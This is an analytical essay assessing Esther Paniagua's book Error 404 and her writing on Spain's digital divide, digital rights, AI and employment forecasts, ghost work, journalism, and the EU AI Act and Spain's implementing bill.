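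Paniagua writes that 13 million people in Spain lack adequate internet coverage and that they are concentrated in almost 27,000 settlements with fewer than ten inhabitants each. These figures are inconsistent, because settlements of that size would hold fewer than 250,000 people in total. Either most of the 13 million live elsewhere and the gap is less rural than she suggests, or the gap is much smaller.

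Paniagua argues that young people are also at risk because many know how to use financial apps but do not understand what they are buying. In 2021 a cryptocurrency named after the series *Squid Game* rose from one cent to more than 2,856 dollars in under a week, but buyers could not sell it, and the organisers vanished with over three million dollars. She calls cryptocurrency a perfect Ponzi scheme, but the term is wrong for what she describes. A Ponzi scheme pays old investors with new investors' money, while in her example a holder talks up the price and then sells. Her warning about losses was still sound. Four months after she gave it, the exchange FTX collapsed, and its customers could not withdraw billions of dollars.

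Bankers have also argued that the problem goes beyond age. In Reuters' *Age before apps revolt galvanises Europe's elderly savers*, the chairman of BBVA, one of Spain's largest banks, called it an issue of "digital skills". This explanation suits the banks because it makes training the solution and lets them keep closing branches. Several banks promised longer counter hours, but none planned to hire extra staff. Banco de España's *The growth of online banking and how to mitigate the risks* adds that many people, especially older ones, choose cash and personal service, and more training would not help someone who prefers a counter.

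Paniagua avoids this weakness by asking for both education and a guaranteed right to bank in person. She wants financial education to include digital skills and security, with particular attention to disadvantaged groups. She called the banks' voluntary protocol for older customers a stopgap. She also welcomed a customer service bill that would let people ask for a human being, but parliament did not pass a version of it until December 2025.

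### The charter of digital rights

Spain's government presented its Carta de Derechos Digitales in July 2021, three months before *Error 404* came out. It deals with many of the same problems as the book, though it is unclear what Paniagua thinks of it. *Carta Derechos Digitales* (Gobierno de España, 2021) has 28 sections, on subjects from privacy and internet access to work, health and AI. Its drafters wanted to show how existing fundamental rights apply online and to suggest policies, not to create new rights.

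Several sections of the charter match her concerns. One supports action on gaps in access, with special attention to older people. Another recognises that public authorities may control dominant platforms within the limits of EU law. The charter also says that people who cannot or do not want to use digital services should have an offline alternative on equal terms when dealing with public offices. It does not extend this to banks, so Paniagua's demand for a right to bank in person goes further.

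The charter is not legally binding, so nobody can win a case on it alone or be fined for ignoring it. Where it repeats binding rules, such as those on data protection, people can enforce those rules. Elsewhere, its value depends on whether lawmakers adopt its ideas. They did so in 2022, when a Spanish equality law cited the charter and required public bodies to encourage transparency and less bias in their algorithms. But that duty applies only where it is technically feasible, which gives officials wide discretion.

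Even people close to the charter want more from it. In November 2025, TELOS published an issue on digital rights in partnership with a government-backed observatory. One contributor, David Francisco Blanco, asked for a charter that works in practice, not just a symbolic one. Carme Artigas, who helped design the charter, called for institutions that can supervise companies and for ways to enforce the rights.

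### Surveillance and public algorithms

Paniagua's known criticism of surveillance mostly concerns companies. According to Vargas Portillo, she warns in the book that remote-working tools such as Microsoft Teams and Zoom can collect data and monitor behaviour, and that their owners could use this to manipulate people. She thinks even governments lack this power. Governments can monitor a chosen target more closely, though. Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO sells to states, can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. Vargas Portillo mentions Pegasus when she argues for stricter rules on espionage. In May 2022 the Spanish government disclosed that it had infected the prime minister's phone.

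Her directory entry lists privacy and surveillance among her subjects, but she is not known to have written about facial recognition or the algorithms that Spanish police and prisons use. Those algorithms show how little the charter can achieve by itself. It promises people information about the data, margin of error and role of any AI that a public body uses in their case. Four years later, the police had still not disclosed exactly how the VioGén algorithm estimates the risk of further gender violence, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Spain* (2025). Binding law has been more effective. In September 2025, after a seven-year campaign by the transparency group Civio, the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the source code of a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills.

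### Digital sovereignty

Paniagua is not known to have made any dated statement on digital sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run its essential digital services without foreign suppliers, or on the rivalry between the United States, China and Europe. Her complaint that a few companies run most online services, which also underlies her warnings about outages, is close to what Spanish officials now argue. The Spanish government's *Soberanía digital* (2026) warns that most critical digital technology comes from American and Chinese suppliers, and that countries like Spain could end up supplying data and buying technology, which it calls "digital colonialism".

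Paniagua blamed a lack of rules, but the EU has passed many since 2021 and still depends on the same companies. Rules can make foreign suppliers behave better without creating European ones. Peirano writes in *Hacia una nueva ilustración digital europea* that Europe leads in regulation but has no industry able to compete, and leaves its large digital infrastructure to the platforms that threaten its sovereignty. *Los no alineados digitales* (2026), a column in the business outlet Invertia, argues that Europe has too often confused sovereignty with regulation, while China planned its industries for a decade.

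Dependence may also make the rules harder to pass. The Commission postponed its technological sovereignty package three times in early 2026, according to *Tecnología, geopolítica y soberanía* (Fernández, 2026), and press reports blamed US pressure to soften the package's effect on American platforms. If those reports are right, Europe will struggle to impose the limits Paniagua wants until it has other suppliers.

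## What does she say about AI, its risks and the EU AI Act?

Paniagua's most detailed known writing on AI is about jobs. In March 2021 she argued that automation need not make workers worse off if governments and companies manage it well. In her book she also warns about discrimination and about authoritarian uses of algorithms. By 2025 she was also discussing how generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or code, affects journalism.

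### The name "artificial intelligence"

In the introduction to *Error 404*, Paniagua writes that people "mistakenly" use the name artificial intelligence for technologies that process complex information. A footnote defines AI as a set of advanced computing techniques that aim to reproduce the workings of the human brain, and that recognise patterns, make suggestions and help with decisions. She doesn't explain her objection to the name, which may be the common one that a program can do all this without understanding anything.

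The best reply is that the name describes a goal. The computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues introduced it in 1955 for research into machines that behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human. A machine can meet that standard without understanding anything. Paniagua's definition is also too narrow, since many AI techniques, such as those that plan delivery routes, don't imitate the brain. The EU AI Act avoids the argument by defining an AI system as one that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

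The same introduction lists automated discrimination and the authoritarian use of personal data and algorithms among the harms of digital technology. Paniagua says AI can also serve worthy purposes, and she wants societies to make those purposes the default.

Automated discrimination is well documented. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring program that counted foreign nationality against people claiming childcare benefit. The authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and the scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. Defenders of algorithms answer that officials discriminate too, and that investigators can test a program, unlike an official, on thousands of cases. That is a good argument for programs that outsiders can inspect, but public bodies often keep theirs secret.

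### What the 47 per cent measures

Paniagua corrects a common misreading of a 2013 University of Oxford study in *When robots didn't take our jobs*, an article she wrote for Barcelona City Council's magazine in March 2021. The study found that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation by the mid-2030s. She explains that this is the share of jobs most vulnerable to automation, and that the researchers have often said, "without much success", that it doesn't mean all those jobs will go.

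The study's method shows why she is right. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, with other machine learning researchers, judged whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model to predict those judgements from traits such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. The 47 per cent is the share of American workers in occupations that scored above 0.7. It measures what technology might be able to do. How many jobs employers automate also depends on wages, the price of the machines, the law and what customers will accept, which the study did not estimate.

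Paniagua also cites the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which estimated that 14 per cent of jobs could disappear within 15 to 20 years and that another 32 per cent would change radically. The OECD's figure for jobs at high risk still measures exposure, but it is much lower mainly because its economists looked at what individual workers do rather than treating everyone in an occupation alike. A bookkeeper who spends half the day with clients is harder to replace than one who only enters figures.

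Both estimates predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Frey and Osborne assumed that creative work would be hard to automate, but generative AI now does a good deal of it. Paniagua's article now looks more accurate on this point. She wrote that highly skilled workers were especially exposed to AI because it could handle planning, reasoning and prediction, while lower-skilled workers were more exposed to robots and ordinary software.

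Early evidence supports her claims about exposure to AI, but supports those about lost jobs less clearly. Economists at Stanford found in 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, relative to less exposed ones. Researchers at Yale found no clear disruption in the American labour market as a whole. Both findings could be right if employers had mostly stopped hiring beginners. However, AI has improved a great deal since these studies.

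### Forecasts that have expired

Several forecasts in the article were for dates that have now passed. The World Economic Forum expected automation to displace 85 million jobs by 2025 and to help create 97 million. Nobody can check these numbers directly, because statistical offices do not record why each job appears or disappears. World unemployment was about 5 per cent in 2025, which is low by historical standards. This is weak support for the Forum's view that there would be no net loss, because the recovery from the pandemic would have raised employment anyway.

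The Forum also wrongly predicted that people and machines would spend equal time on existing tasks by 2025. In its 2023 survey, employers estimated that machines did 34 per cent of tasks, about one percentage point more than in 2020. In its January 2025 report, employers said that people working alone did 47 per cent of tasks, technology alone did 22 per cent, and the two shared the rest.

The consultancy Gartner predicted that machines would do 69 per cent of managers' routine work by 2024, which was almost certainly far too high given the Forum's figures. Paniagua also repeats an estimate that the market for cobots (robots that work alongside people) would grow eightfold by 2026. MarketsandMarkets, which made the estimate, later valued the 2025 market at less than a quarter of its forecast for 2026.

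She also writes that, according to the consultancy McKinsey, 94 per cent of jobs in food service and building occupations could disappear. It is unclear which jobs this figure covers, but it more likely refers only to those that the pandemic had put at risk. If it means all jobs in these occupations, it was badly wrong, since employment in Spanish hotels and restaurants had passed its pre-pandemic level by 2023.

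Paniagua attributes all of these forecasts to others, so the failed predictions are not her own. But she does not explain how the forecasters reached their numbers, or mention that consultancies and market research companies have a commercial interest in making automation look urgent.

### The scenario with too few robots

The article opens in an ageing Barcelona in 2030, where employers have fewer people to hire and still lack the robots that forecasters had predicted. Countries have invested too little, and AI still can't do work that needs empathy. Paniagua adapted this scenario from a 2019 essay in *The Economist*, and presents it as a possibility rather than her own forecast. She supports it with a forecast from a 2019 Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study that industrialised countries would have more vacancies than workers over the next two decades.

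The part about slow progress in AI already looks wrong for work done on a computer. In "Remote Labor Index", Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects. The best agent produced work at least as good as a professional's on 2.5 per cent of them. In "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", Anthropic (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent on the same index at high effort.

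But the index covers only projects that a freelancer can deliver online. It does not test whether machines can do physical work such as washing an elderly patient or repairing a roof, and an ageing city would need more people for that work. Barcelona could therefore have too many designers and too few carers in 2030. The scenario also assumes a shrinking workforce, but immigration has kept Spain's workforce growing. Spanish unemployment had fallen to about 10 per cent by the end of 2025, from above 16 per cent when Paniagua wrote, but many people were still looking for work.

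### Ghost work

Automation was supposed to have robots working for robots, Paniagua writes, but "it is us humans who often work for robots". Her strongest argument that machines don't simply replace people comes from the American anthropologist Mary Gray, who describes a "paradox of the last mile of automation". Every attempt to remove human labour creates new tasks for humans, because the algorithms are too flawed to manage alone. People label the data that AI systems learn from and moderate what users post. Companies hire many of them by the task through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Gray calls them ghost workers because users rarely know they exist.

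She says hundreds of millions of people do this kind of work, which is probably an overestimate. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people did online gig work of any kind, including translation and design. But she is right about the poor conditions. In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, to make ChatGPT safer.

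Ghost work could be temporary, since better AI systems can label data and moderate posts themselves. TikTok moved to replace moderators in Berlin with AI and outside contractors in 2025. Under Gray's paradox, new tasks should then replace the old ones, and so far they have. AI companies now pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and mark difficult exercises for their models. These jobs pay far better, but they aren't open to a Kenyan moderator without a professional qualification. Human work behind AI may therefore continue even if most of today's ghost workers lose their jobs.

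### Do institutions decide the outcome?

Paniagua accepts that the trend in 2021 was bad. She cites Frey's 2019 book *The Technology Trap*, which separates technologies that help workers do more from technologies that replace them. Frey concluded that the second kind was predominant and that the middle class was most at risk. She also worries about job quality, since the International Labour Organization had found that most new jobs were in services that add relatively little value per worker.

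Her conclusion is still hopeful because she thinks people can change the trend. She takes her main argument from the MIT study. Between 1940 and 1980, technology advanced quickly and American wages rose fairly evenly. After 1980, technology kept advancing, but only people with at least a four-year degree had sustained income growth. The study argues that education, labour law, public investment and taxes can spread the gains again. Paniagua agrees that the outcome depends on institutions and public and private leadership.

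Two changes in Spain soon supported her view. In May 2021, two months after the article, the government approved a law that presumes delivery riders to be employees. A labour reform that December restricted temporary contracts, and their share of employment fell from about a quarter to about a sixth. But institutions can also be slow. The delivery company Glovo kept using self-employed riders and did not agree to hire them until December 2024.

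The strongest objection is that technology itself may have caused much of the change after 1980. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attributed 50 to 70 per cent of the change in the American wage structure since then to automation that displaced workers from routine tasks. AI could have a larger effect. If it can do most jobs for less than a person needs to live on, training people for other jobs will not protect their wages. Governments could tax the owners of AI and share the money, so Paniagua could still be right that institutions decide who benefits. But redistribution would matter much more, and education much less, than she and the MIT study suggest.

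### Generative AI and journalism

In September 2024, Paniagua gave a talk on what to expect from AI, for a programme run by the Spanish bank Santander. The organisers' account, *Esther Paniagua tells you what you can (and can't) expect* (Santander X Explorer, 2024), records audience questions about lost jobs, ethics and the environment, but not her answers.

Her views are clearer in her August 2025 appearance on *A Journalist's Guide To AI*, a podcast by Yumi Wilson, who teaches journalism at San Francisco State University. Wilson says in *The Future of AI in Journalism with Esther Paniagua* that Paniagua argued good journalism needs regulation, stable funding and responsible development of technology to survive. They also discussed a prediction that AI could generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026.

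It is unclear whether Paniagua endorsed that prediction or only reported it. It had circulated since at least 2022, when the European police agency Europol repeated it. The search marketing company Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new online articles, and found that the share had stopped growing in 2024. People still wrote most of the articles near the top of Google's results. The prediction therefore looks far too high, especially since online content also includes everything people published in earlier decades.

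AI summaries in search results are a more immediate threat to publishers. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15 per cent of searches without one. Publishers lose readers this way even when the summary relies on their reporting.

Paniagua cited Columbia University research estimating that Google owes American publishers 10 to 12 billion dollars a year for their content, and that Facebook owes 1.9 billion. The sums depend heavily on how the researchers divided the value that news and platforms create together. Google, by contrast, found no measurable change in its advertising revenue in a test that removed European news from the search results of 1 per cent of users in eight EU countries, including Spain. Google had an obvious interest in that result, and the test measured search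 rather than the value of news for training AI. Publishers probably have a better claim to payment for AI training and summaries than for ordinary links, which send them readers.

Wilson also reports that Paniagua raised the carbon footprint of data centres and favoured informed consumer choices and public protest as ways to hold companies to account. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and that their consumption would more than double by 2030. One person's choice of chatbot makes almost no difference to that consumption, but protest can do more because councils and governments decide where companies may build data centres and how much water they may take.

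### Existential risk and the call for a pause

Paniagua is not known to have published a view on existential risk from AI or on the March 2023 open letter whose signatories asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

Spanish newspapers covered such warnings widely at the time. *Inteligencia artificial en el debate público*, a study of 2,705 articles from six Spanish newspapers between December 2022 and November 2023, found that AI often appeared as an abstract, uncontrollable force. The researchers argue that this portrayal makes people less aware that humans are responsible for developing and regulating AI. They also found voices that played down the risks and tried to discredit those who warned of them.

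### The AI Act and Spain's bill

Paniagua is not known to have commented on any specific provision of the EU AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, sets duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and regulates general-purpose models. Her known position is the general one in *Error 404*, which favours common rules without what Fundación Bankinter calls "hyper-regulating". She also lists digital regulation among her subjects in her directory entry, and she discussed the American and European approaches to it with Wilson.

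Critics of EU regulation could accept that principle and still say the AI Act breaks it, because small companies can't afford the lawyers and paperwork that large ones can. The EU partly conceded the point on 24 July 2026, when it published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, according to Economist & Jurist's *Europa reescribe el AI Act* (2026). The change gives companies more time to prepare. It also has a drawback for people who share Paniagua's concern about automated discrimination, because the Commission had proposed to delay the rules for high-risk systems, which include checks for biased data.

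Spain still needs a national law to put the Act fully into effect. The government approved a first draft in March 2025. Suarez Puga (2026) said in *¿Regular Para Innovar?* that the draft looked like a copy of the EU Act in the form of a national law. In 2026 ministers approved a bill and sent it to parliament, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). It is unclear how far the bill has progressed since.

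The bill goes beyond the Act in places. Authorities could withdraw an AI system from the Spanish market after a serious incident. Central government would have to keep an inventory of every AI system it uses in administrative procedures, including those the Act does not class as high-risk. The bill also provides for a national database of AI systems that manage critical infrastructure. *Error 404* warns about this kind of dependence on digital systems.

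AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, would handle much of the enforcement. It would share responsibility for AI in employment, education and biometrics with the data protection authority and the judiciary's governing council. Anyone could report a suspected breach to AESIA anonymously, and the agency would have ten working days to decide whether to open a case or pass it to another authority. The most serious breaches could bring fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

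Linklaters also reports that the EU agreed in May 2026 to add AI that generates sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material to the Act's list of banned systems. Spain proposed both additions, with French support.
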